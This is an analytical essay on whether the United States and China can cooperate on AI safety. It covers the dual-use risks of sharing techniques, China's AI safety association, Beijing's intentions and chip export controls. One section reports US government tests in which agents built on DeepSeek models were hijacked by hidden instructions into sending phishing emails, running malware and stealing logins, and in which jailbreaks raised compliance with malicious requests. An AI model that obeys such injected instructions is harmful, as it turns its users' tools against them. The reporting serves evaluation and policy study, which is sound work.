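Early PALs took a code of three or four digits. Later models take as many as twelve and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A thief might try to wire around the lock, so designers buried the lock deep in the weapon and made sure that tampering would ruin the bomb.

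In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. A lock that stopped a rogue Soviet officer from firing a warhead made Americans safer too. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied this history in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* draws on his article to explain that the sharing worked because both governments could see the benefit and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

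RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares this success with two failures. RAND, a research organisation that began as a US Air Force project, argues that American and Soviet experts could cooperate on PALs partly because they had a history of contact. The United States had no such history with China or Pakistan, which hindered sharing PALs with either, although other circumstances tended to favour it. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan's military to keep its weapons closer to launch, increasing the overall danger.

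That fear was reasonable, because the locks had a similar effect on American commanders. They long resisted PALs, then accepted them because they could disperse locked weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. The worry about readiness also makes RAND's main lesson less certain, because it might explain the Pakistani case by itself, and three countries are too few to show that earlier contact makes the difference.

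RAND infers that Americans should get to know Chinese AI safety experts now, even if they share nothing technical, because cooperation in a later emergency may depend on those relationships. It considers risk management and incident reporting the safer subjects to discuss.

### How a safety technique helps an army

Many AI safety techniques make a model more useful because they change the model itself, whereas a permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, doesn't make the weapon more powerful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to earn better ratings. Developers use RLHF to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes them better at following instructions in general. RAND adds that a Chinese developer could use it to instil Communist Party ideology as easily as an American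 one could instil respect for freedom.

Tests can also be dual use. A developer can train a model to score higher on a test of breaking into computer networks, which makes the model better at hacking. Even basic research carries some risk. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is meant to help people check that a system is safe, but RAND notes that in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs. Such designs are especially valuable to developers who are short of chips, as many in China are.

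Reliability techniques are probably the hardest case. Suppose an American laboratory finds a way to stop image-recognition models from failing on blurred pictures. A hospital in Wuhan could use the method to find more tumours. The Chinese army could use it to help drones recognise tanks through smoke, which would give commanders a reason to deploy drones they had grounded as unreliable. The Americans can't share the method for only one of these uses.

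RAND compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. If Chinese AI became more trustworthy, China would be more likely to use it in weapons and critical infrastructure, which would make China a stronger competitor. People concerned about catastrophic risk have their own reason to hesitate, because a system that is somewhat safer but still unreliable might start a military crisis or cause an accident that spreads beyond China's borders.

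The argument applies better to repairs than to warnings. A commander who learns how to fix a fault may use the system more boldly, but knowing only that the fault exists may lead the commander to use it less. The memos on AI failures that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams exchanged were closer to warnings, though a skilled engineer can still use a warning to work out the repair.

RAND accepts that there is some truth in the objection that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

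### What researchers already share

Much of this knowledge is public, and some of it comes from Americans and Chinese working together. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the most common home of Americans' foreign co-authors since 2017, when it overtook Britain. Most safety papers by American researchers still have no foreign co-author.

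Joint papers are also a small share of AI research. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* counted 141 among the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Researchers more often build on each other's published work. Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 63 papers with American authors, while 292 papers with Chinese authors featured the transformer, a Google design that underlies most modern language models. Ding told the magazine that the two countries' AI ecosystems are "inextricably enmeshed".

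Collaboration seems to be weakening, though. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in international co-authorship in machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to a decline in joint work between American and Chinese researchers.

Americans also have more safety research to share. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimates that 30% of AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had American authors and 12% had Chinese ones. Among the most cited articles, the shares were 44% and 18%. The count uses a broad definition of safety, and it may understate China's share because it omits articles published only in Chinese. Even so, an exchange of techniques would probably have favoured China in those years.

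An official refusal to share safety techniques would do little to keep the published ones from China. It could protect unpublished knowledge held by laboratories and governments, such as the best methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, and the practical dispute is mostly about that knowledge.

### Ranking research by its risks

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* is the most systematic attempt to sort AI safety research by how risky it would be to share. Ben Bucknall of Oxford and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum led a team of 22 authors. The others included Yoshua Bengio, two people from RAND, one from the Carnegie Endowment, and one each from GovAI and IAPS, which are both catastrophe-minded.

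Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks of joint work. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, or help a rival catch up with the leader. It could also expose secrets about other technology. For example, studying how AI might attack the power grid may require detailed knowledge of the grid. Finally, it could give a partner a chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

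The first risk matters most in the catastrophic-risk frame and the second in the competition frame. The paper notes that the first can be a reason not to do the research even without a partner. Most policy papers on cooperation call both risks "capabilities", which hides the fact that a technique can be high on one risk and low on the other.

The authors then rated four areas of research against each risk.

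| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

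Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They score best because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main risk the paper identifies is political, since companies and governments sometimes shape international standards to suit themselves. It gives an example involving Chinese firms but describes such abuse as more the exception than the rule.

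Verification researchers look for ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Checking a claim doesn't improve the system, so the first two risks are small. But an inspector in a data centre might see how its security works, and a partner who helped design the checking tool could build in a way to cheat. The paper suggests developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

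Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. This area scores worst overall because a cluster of chips that can run safety experiments can also train a harmful model. In the paper's assessment, general software for running tests, such as Inspect from Britain's AI Safety Institute, is much less risky.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. To find the limits of a model's abilities, testers need techniques that draw out its best performance, and those techniques are useful to everyone. The paper's example is the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' results on many tasks. Testers use it, and developers have put it into the standing instructions of commercial models. Tests of a model's abilities in biology or cyberattacks also require specialist knowledge that governments guard. Sharing tests for bias or false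 statements carries much less risk of revealing such techniques or knowledge.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easiest areas for rivals to cooperate on, but they don't want governments to avoid the other two. They say they didn't study the benefits of each area, which limits how much a policymaker can learn from the ranking. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new, so the other side may also learn little from them. A dangerous-capability test is riskier to share but could do far more good in a laboratory that has never run one. The ratings are also judgements, and someone who thinks a few months' lead could be decisive might rate several of the risks higher.

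### What the two countries' documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines what each country already says it cares about, rather than what would be safe to share. Ding was a co-author.

The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Government documents made up most of the American set and about half of the Chinese one, and both sets included papers by AI companies. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. They read every document line by line in its original language and labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed, using a scheme adapted from CSET's. Two of the researchers then separately graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their differences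 by discussion.

On risks, they found strong overlap between the two countries on reliability and on telling users how a system works. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, performance in unusual conditions, and the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions, and weak only on privacy. The countries agreed less on governance. Both wanted to use AI itself to improve safety and to consult a range of outside groups. They agreed partly on testing, audits, watermarks and model registration, and hardly at all on legal liability or on controlling inputs such as data and computing power.

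The "moderate" grade for dangerous capabilities hides large differences between the Chinese and American documents. A Chinese standard from early 2024 mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. CAICT, the government-backed think tank, tested models on hazardous chemicals but classified them as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the question was how much an AI system would add to what a would-be attacker could already do. A model that refuses to discuss nerve gas passes the Chinese test, but it could still fail the American one if it helps with each step of making the gas when the user doesn't mention the purpose. The researchers found some Chinese concern about self-replication and escape from human control, but much less than in the American documents.

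Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that officials discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals. They would leave reliability and robustness to technical standards bodies, which would cover commercial products and avoid national security.

That division is sensible, but it doesn't remove the dual-use problem. Reliability is one of the two risk areas on which the documents agree most, and it is also what an army most wants from a weapon. Preventing the theft of model weights raises the same problem. Both countries want to keep weights from criminals, but a Chinese company that learned to protect its weights would also be protecting them from American spies.

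The American half of the comparison is dated because 161 of its 189 passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's cancelled executive order. The authors acknowledge this and expect some continuity. They also say that talks wouldn't necessarily do the most good on subjects where the two sides share common ground. The study is best read as a guide to subjects on which each side would recognise the other's vocabulary, and even that would have been useful at the Geneva talks.

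### Methods without findings

By 2026 some writers had taken a position between sharing techniques freely and avoiding technical subjects. In the Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) propose that the two countries discuss how to look for dangers but each keep its findings to itself. Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, was one of Bucknall's co-authors.

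Their main example is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find ways around its safety controls. American and Chinese experts could compare how to set up such an exercise, use other AI models as attackers, and test an agent that browses the web by itself. They could also discuss how to run a secure laboratory study of whether AI helps people make dangerous substances, and which harmless experiment could replace the real one. As in Singer's proposal for official talks, each side would withhold the prompts that worked and its specialised knowledge of biology and chemistry.

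Knight and Singer make a similar distinction for safeguards. The two countries could discuss filters and limits on what an AI agent may do, because these are outside the model, but not anything that requires access to the model's inner workings. China also has to improve its ability to test models, or it would have little to contribute. American government tests have found Chinese models easier to misuse.

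The distinction between methods and findings is useful because a negotiator could explain it in a minute, but explaining a method can reveal a finding. An expert who explains why a certain harmless microbe makes a good stand-in also reveals something about which dangerous one worries her. The most useful thing a red team can give a developer is often the exact prompt that broke the model, which is a finding. Chinese developers would have to find such prompts themselves, so the proposal works best with laboratories that are already competent.

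The proposal also suits misuse better than loss of control. Filters can stop a criminal from getting a recipe for a toxin. Someone who fears loss of control would also want developers to share ways of training models not to deceive people, or of detecting deception from inside the model. Knight and Singer would rule out sharing much of that work, so catastrophe-minded institutions would give up some of the exchange they care about most.

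### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment asks for even less coordination in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and contact between them would help both do it better. He treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

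Sheehan would still share some techniques, favoring those that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique would make a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", he thinks Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If exchanging techniques directly looks too risky, experts can discuss general approaches instead, which is close to what Knight and Singer propose. Sheehan considers ways of testing for dangerous new abilities among the most valuable things the two countries could share.

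The percentages are only an illustration, since nobody can measure safety and capability on scales that would allow such a calculation. The test also leaves out RAND's concern about seatbelts. A technique that adds nothing to what a model can do might still lead an army to deploy the model. An American official using Sheehan's test would have to consider both how capable the safer model would be and how China would behave with it.

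Sheehan argues more persuasively that contact has value even without trust. Americans shouldn't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but a long technical conversation usually shows whether someone has thought hard about a problem. Contact can also weaken the assumption that the other side is neglecting safety, an assumption the IAPS study of dialogues warned about. Sheehan admits that understanding a danger doesn't guarantee action. The approach offers little protection against a government that understands a risk and decides to take it. Sheehan also admits that the whole approach may not be enough if AI becomes much more dangerous.

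Something like this already happens unofficially. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare their countries' rules for the most advanced AI. They could compare the rules without either group revealing anything about a model.

### Where security and safety institutions agree

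RAND, which has a background in defence research, and the Safe AI Forum, which exists to prevent catastrophes, both recommend starting with shared risk-management procedures and ways of reporting incidents. IAPS reached a similar view before either of them, in a 2024 guide to subjects that experts can discuss without leaking secrets. The guide, which Bucknall and colleagues quote, suggests comparing lessons from each country's regulation. RAND and Sheehan both add that Americans could learn from China here, because Chinese regulators have more practice. All three of the Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of incident reporting.

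The sources do agree, but they are less independent than their institutional affiliations suggest. Siddiqui helped lead both 2025 papers, Singer contributed to one and commented on the other, and RAND staff co-wrote the first. A hawkish analyst at another institution might draw up a shorter list.

The writers disagree about testing. RAND thinks it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether, and cites cyber evaluations as a safety tool that a rival could use for other purposes. Sheehan, Knight and Singer favor discussing tests for dangerous abilities while withholding some details. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* goes further and names suitable partners: CAICT for evaluations, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for both evaluations and research.

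The positions so far roughly match what the founding frames predict, but the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is an exception. This Washington think tank wants American industry to stay ahead of China's, yet in November 2025 it promoted a China Daily article by its own Daniel Castro that called for joint research and joint red-team testing with China. Castro argued that the two countries don't need common laws to cooperate on technical safety, and cited American–Soviet work on nuclear safety. If his argument is taken at face value, he would share more than Knight and Singer would. ITIF's summary doesn't cover how to prevent leaks, but an opinion piece in a Chinese state newspaper is a poor place to discuss that at length, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

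The disagreement about testing depends largely on how much a short American lead matters. RAND's caution makes sense if a few months could decide who dominates AI, because even a small leak would then do serious damage. If the lead will shrink anyway, or if an accident in a Chinese laboratory is likely to hurt Americans before the lead helps them, withholding a good test seems riskier than sharing it. People at either kind of institution could hold either view.

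## China's AI safety institute and the question of Beijing's intentions

Joint testing, like most kinds of engagement, will achieve little if the Chinese government isn't worried about the dangers being tested for. Since February 2025 China has had the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which is led by people who clearly are worried. How much the government lets CnAISDA do is a fair indication of whether the country's leaders share that worry.

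### How CnAISDA came about

Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews, reports that this made a small group of well-connected Chinese experts want one too. Most were veterans of the unofficial dialogues. Andrew Yao convenes the scientists' meetings, and Fu Ying chaired the Tsinghua centre that holds talks with Brookings. Xue Lan of Tsinghua advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had signed the CAIS statement on extinction.

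In June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. A month later the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating an AI safety supervision system. It listed the goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations" rather than AI escaping human control. Rival institutes then opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the national institute.

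The government ended the contest without picking a winner. CnAISDA, which made its debut beside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a network of existing organisations. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) names the eight founders:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of AI
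- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT, the government-backed think tank that tests models
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

CCID is the surprising inclusion, because it belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and does work for military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support, or to speak for economic development among the many people who worry about safety.

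China also had a diplomatic reason to want an institute. Other countries' institutes had formed an international network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes CnAISDA as a way for China to take part in international discussions of AI safety.

### What it can and cannot do

Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, and it tests models for skills such as hacking. In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Several of its members test models, but there is no public evidence that the association can make a company submit a model or delay a release.

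Even the name changes with the audience. The English version puts safety before development, and the Chinese version puts development first.

Singer and colleagues conclude that the Chinese government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions of the most advanced AI. In their account, an association that speaks for China abroad lets Beijing do so without imposing rules on its own developers. Chinese leaders badly want those developers to produce economic growth, especially since the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by the same three writers, reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has confirmed the government's backing, though how close the association is to the state remains unclear.

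The document CnAISDA presented in Paris calls for more than CnAISDA has the power to carry out. It calls for scientific agreement on red lines and, in the English version, for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might threaten human existence. The Chinese version calls only for early warning. The difference matters a little because someone has to decide where a threshold lies, which a promise to give early warning doesn't require.

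By July 2026 the association was at least hosting more technical work. At a closed workshop in Shanghai, more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants, some of them from American and British delegations, discussed how to test advanced models and recognise each other's standards. Yao warned of misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's own thinking. He also described his team's work on automated testing. However, the research came from the association's members, and its own role was still to bring people together.

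### What Chinese leaders have said

China's science ministry called for human control of AI in a set of ethical norms it published in 2021, before CnAISDA existed. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

Xi Jinping repeated those three measures in July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), he said that AI must always stay under human control and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He repeated the point about human control in Washington that September. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, who commented on the Shanghai speech for DigiChina, noted that Chinese leaders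 used to leave safety to the end of their speeches. Lu thinks they took the danger less seriously while Chinese models were far behind. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading AI safety researcher at the conference joked that Xi's safety comments "could have been written by me".

Directly after the call for human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a line that researcher would probably not have written. It is almost certainly a complaint about American technology controls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it, quotes the speech in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) but omits that line. The memo also mixes statements by Chinese leaders with warnings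 from Yao and Zeng, whose views nobody disputes. The official quotations are real, and some are striking, such as the Chinese ambassador's statement to the UN Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". But the memo makes Beijing seem closer to MIRI than the full texts suggest.

It is also unclear who is supposed to be in control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out in the same forum that "controllable" has had several meanings in Chinese AI policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from 2025, includes preventing loss of control. But as Remler (2026) points out in *Red Lines*, a report for CNAS, the framework also counts "challenges to existing social order" and "supply chain safety" among its safety risks.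 A Party official could sincerely agree with everything Xi said about control while thinking mainly of censorship, such as keeping chatbots from discussing Tiananmen.

In Shanghai, people close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that in practice "safety" means security and control of information. Companies mostly treated safety as obeying the rules, and loss of control over AI was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. The contacts are unnamed, but their account fits the published rules.

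### The American tests of DeepSeek

The best-known evidence about Chinese practice comes from the US government. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, published tests of three DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. CAISI compared the DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 sets of tasks. It ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models on its own machines, so the results apply to the models and not to DeepSeek's app, which might have extra filters.

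In one test, CAISI measured how easily AI agents could be hijacked. An agent can read email, open files and run programs for its user, and an attacker can hide instructions in something the agent reads. In a simulated environment, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details.

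Another test used jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model answers it when it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations to measure how often they repeated Party talking points. Remler reports that, in Chinese, the share of answers that did so rose from 9.3% for the original R1 to 25.7% for R1-0528, released four months later. Some of this may come from the training data rather than deliberate training. But Chinese law requires models to reflect "core socialist values", and DeepSeek evidently found it easier to make a model follow the Party line than to make it refuse to help criminals.

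The numbers show that in 2025 a leading Chinese company released models that were easy to misuse, but not why. DeepSeek may have lacked time, staff or computing power for safety work, or its managers may not have cared. Regulators may have checked the models' political answers and little else. Each would be a failure of practice, and the last would reveal something about the state's priorities, but none would show that Beijing wants dangerous models in circulation or that Xi's worry about loss of control is fake. The tests I have described covered criminal misuse and propaganda, and a model that is easy to jailbreak isn't necessarily more likely to escape its owners' control.

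The American government had its own message to send, too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

Within a year of the DeepSeek tests, another Chinese developer had fixed some of the worst weaknesses. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the company formerly called Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exercises in building a working cyberattack without saying that the purpose was criminal. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. Anyone who downloads such a model can also remove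 its safeguards.

Remler describes a similar recovery. When Chinese companies moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the share of harmful biology questions their models refused fell from 98% to 6% at Tencent and from 96% to 7% at ByteDance. The rates recovered only after public tests had exposed the fall. Remler concludes that the companies add safety measures to improve their published scores. That seems right, but it's also a decent argument for publishing more tests, and perhaps for helping Chinese laboratories run them.

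### Remler's reading and Carnegie's

Remler, who attended the Geneva talks as an American official, argues in *Red Lines* that the whole Chinese system of AI governance is "an instrument of political control". The Party, he says, tolerates no independent centre of power and can legally compel any company to help its intelligence services. The AI rules extend that power by requiring developers to give the authorities access to training data and to the inner values of their models, and to pass a security assessment before offering a product to the public. He thinks Beijing leaves "AI safety" undefined abroad so that foreigners won't notice what it means at home. He calls the case for cooperating on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of all this, whatever its merits on narrow technical questions.

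None of his six recommendations involves talking to China. For example, he wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release, and the State Department to meet allies every month to share what they know.

Remler is convincing about what the rules are for, since the purpose is written into many of them. But Beijing may also have other worries. A party that tolerates no rival power has good reason to fear an AI that obeys nobody, and officials who can hold back a chatbot over its politics could also hold one back because it helps people make pathogens. Remler mostly sets aside AI that acts beyond anyone's control, because it may not be a specifically Chinese problem and other researchers study it. Many supporters of cooperation care most about that danger, so *Red Lines* can't show that they are wrong about it.

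Singer and colleagues accept that Beijing puts growth first, but they think foreign ideas about safety are still spreading through Chinese institutions. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that closely resemble the ones developers had made at the Seoul summit. Concordia AI's work is based on a similar hope. The framework for severe risks that it wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory adapts foreign methods for Chinese use, and the laboratory used the British institute's software to run its tests. Xiao (2026) goes further in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, claiming that China has "repeatedly demonstrated" its openness to dialogue. Her evidence is mostly policy documents and expert meetings, which show a willingness to talk.

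Concordia AI and Xiao both work to promote the cooperation they recommend, so their optimism needs independent evidence, and the Carnegie authors provide only some. Their later article in AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. DeepSeek was not among the Chinese companies that renewed their domestic promises in 2025. The Carnegie authors also say that CnAISDA has taken little substantive action on global risks.

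The two sides disagree more about which facts matter than about the facts themselves. Remler asks what Chinese AI could do to the United States, and Yao's sincerity hardly affects the answer. The Carnegie work examines how Chinese policy might change, and people like Yao are the most likely to change it. This disagreement roughly matches the concerns on which the institutions were founded, but their funding doesn't divide the same way. Coefficient Giving, the foundation that launched CSET because it feared catastrophe, also paid for *Red Lines*.

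### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest institutional effort on AI is the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), not CnAISDA. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), WAICO's aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Its members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, but no major Western democracy.

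The offers Xi announced alongside it have little to do with severe risks. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, set up cooperation centres with regional blocs such as the African Union, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that WAICO is a bid to compete with the United States over the rules for AI and a way to get poorer countries to adopt Chinese technology. Schaefer added that China's earlier organisations for governing technology have not been especially successful.

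Graylin and colleagues judge that China's intent is competitive, but that much of what WAICO offers is useful and overlaps with the UN's goals. Governments seem to want it. In the more than 1,500 submissions the UN collected that month for its own AI dialogue, governments' first priority was building their own capacity, while most groups outside government put safety first. Graylin and colleagues want Western countries to seek observer status and join technical work on testing standards, because a boycott would leave the subject to Beijing.

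WAICO could also make agreement on safety harder. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan, a founding member, warned against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, interpreted this as criticism of American chip controls. Drexel described the same suspicion of safety arguments in *Promethean Rivalry*, and it now has an organisation behind it. If WAICO's members come to see limits on dangerous models as a pretext for rich countries to deny them technology, China would find it awkward to propose any, even if its leaders wanted to. For now WAICO is a diplomatic effort to gain influence, and its programme does not yet cover safety, although its charter does.

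### What Beijing could do to settle the question

The useful evidence would be actions that require Beijing to give something up and that make sense on only one reading of its intentions. More speeches won't settle the matter, because Beijing would be likely to make them on either reading.

| What to watch | A sign of worry about severe risks | A sign of control or influence |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | A regulator delays a leading model because it could help with weapons or cyberattacks | New checks cover only political content |
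| Limits on open models | Limits depend on dangerous abilities and apply at home too | Limits apply only to foreigners |
| CnAISDA | It gets a budget, staff and access to unreleased models | It remains a host and spokesman |
| Company promises | Companies publish their risk thresholds and test results | Results stay anonymous or secret |
| WAICO | Its first programme includes tests for severe risks | It offers only training and Chinese products |

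A delayed release would be the most convincing evidence of Beijing's intentions. Suppose a model answers questions about Taiwan exactly as the censors want but fails a test for biological risks, and the authorities hold it back while its American competitors sell theirs. Neither censorship nor diplomacy would explain that decision. Schaefer expects more testing before release in any case, so what the tests cover will matter more than their number.

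Limits on open models may come first. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models. Arcesati cautions that such a policy might reflect fear of the models or merely fear of losing Chinese know-how. The two motives would produce different rules, because protecting trade secrets mainly requires controlling downloads abroad, while preventing misuse also requires controlling who downloads dangerous models within China.

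Some kinds of cooperation require Beijing to share more of the United States' worries about AI than others do. Graylin and colleagues think Chinese regulators are unlikely to be receptive to proposals about loss of control, but might be open to joint work against criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The Party, as Remler describes it, would also want to stop them. An agreement to limit the most advanced AI would require much more shared worry, because Chinese leaders would have to fear their own laboratories' success.

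## Chip export controls: a policy both sides have supported

The United States can hold back Chinese AI without Beijing's agreement by refusing to sell China chips. Supporters of this policy include people who want to beat China and people who mainly fear AI itself, though their arguments differ. This makes the policy a good test of how much an institution's founding frame predicts.

### What the controls restrict

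In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The first rules capped a combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, built a version for China with slower connections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk in early 2025 that his company soon noticed ways to train models despite the slower connections. The Commerce Department closed this loophole in 2023 and later added more equipment and Chinese companies to its lists.

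The US has also loosened the controls at times. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi in October 2025, Trump let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The Commerce Department has considered applications case by case since January 2026. It approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

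Few of the chips reached Chinese buyers. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. By then Beijing was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries came in August, but each buyer had to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it told investors that it had stopped shipping them, but didn't say why. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not admit them in bulk.

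That same month Washington tightened the rules on renting chips. Chinese companies had been able to use American chips in foreign data centres because the controls covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is roughly 750 H200 chips, based on the chip's published specifications. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned, because officials fear that chips sold there end up in China.

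### Two arguments for one policy

Competition-minded supporters want to preserve the American lead. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a House committee for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) says Chinese AI is about seven months behind and lists semiconductors among China's main weaknesses. He says Chinese companies compensate partly by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has counted 16 million exchanges with its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If China lacks chips, selling them would give away the American advantage that is hardest to steal.

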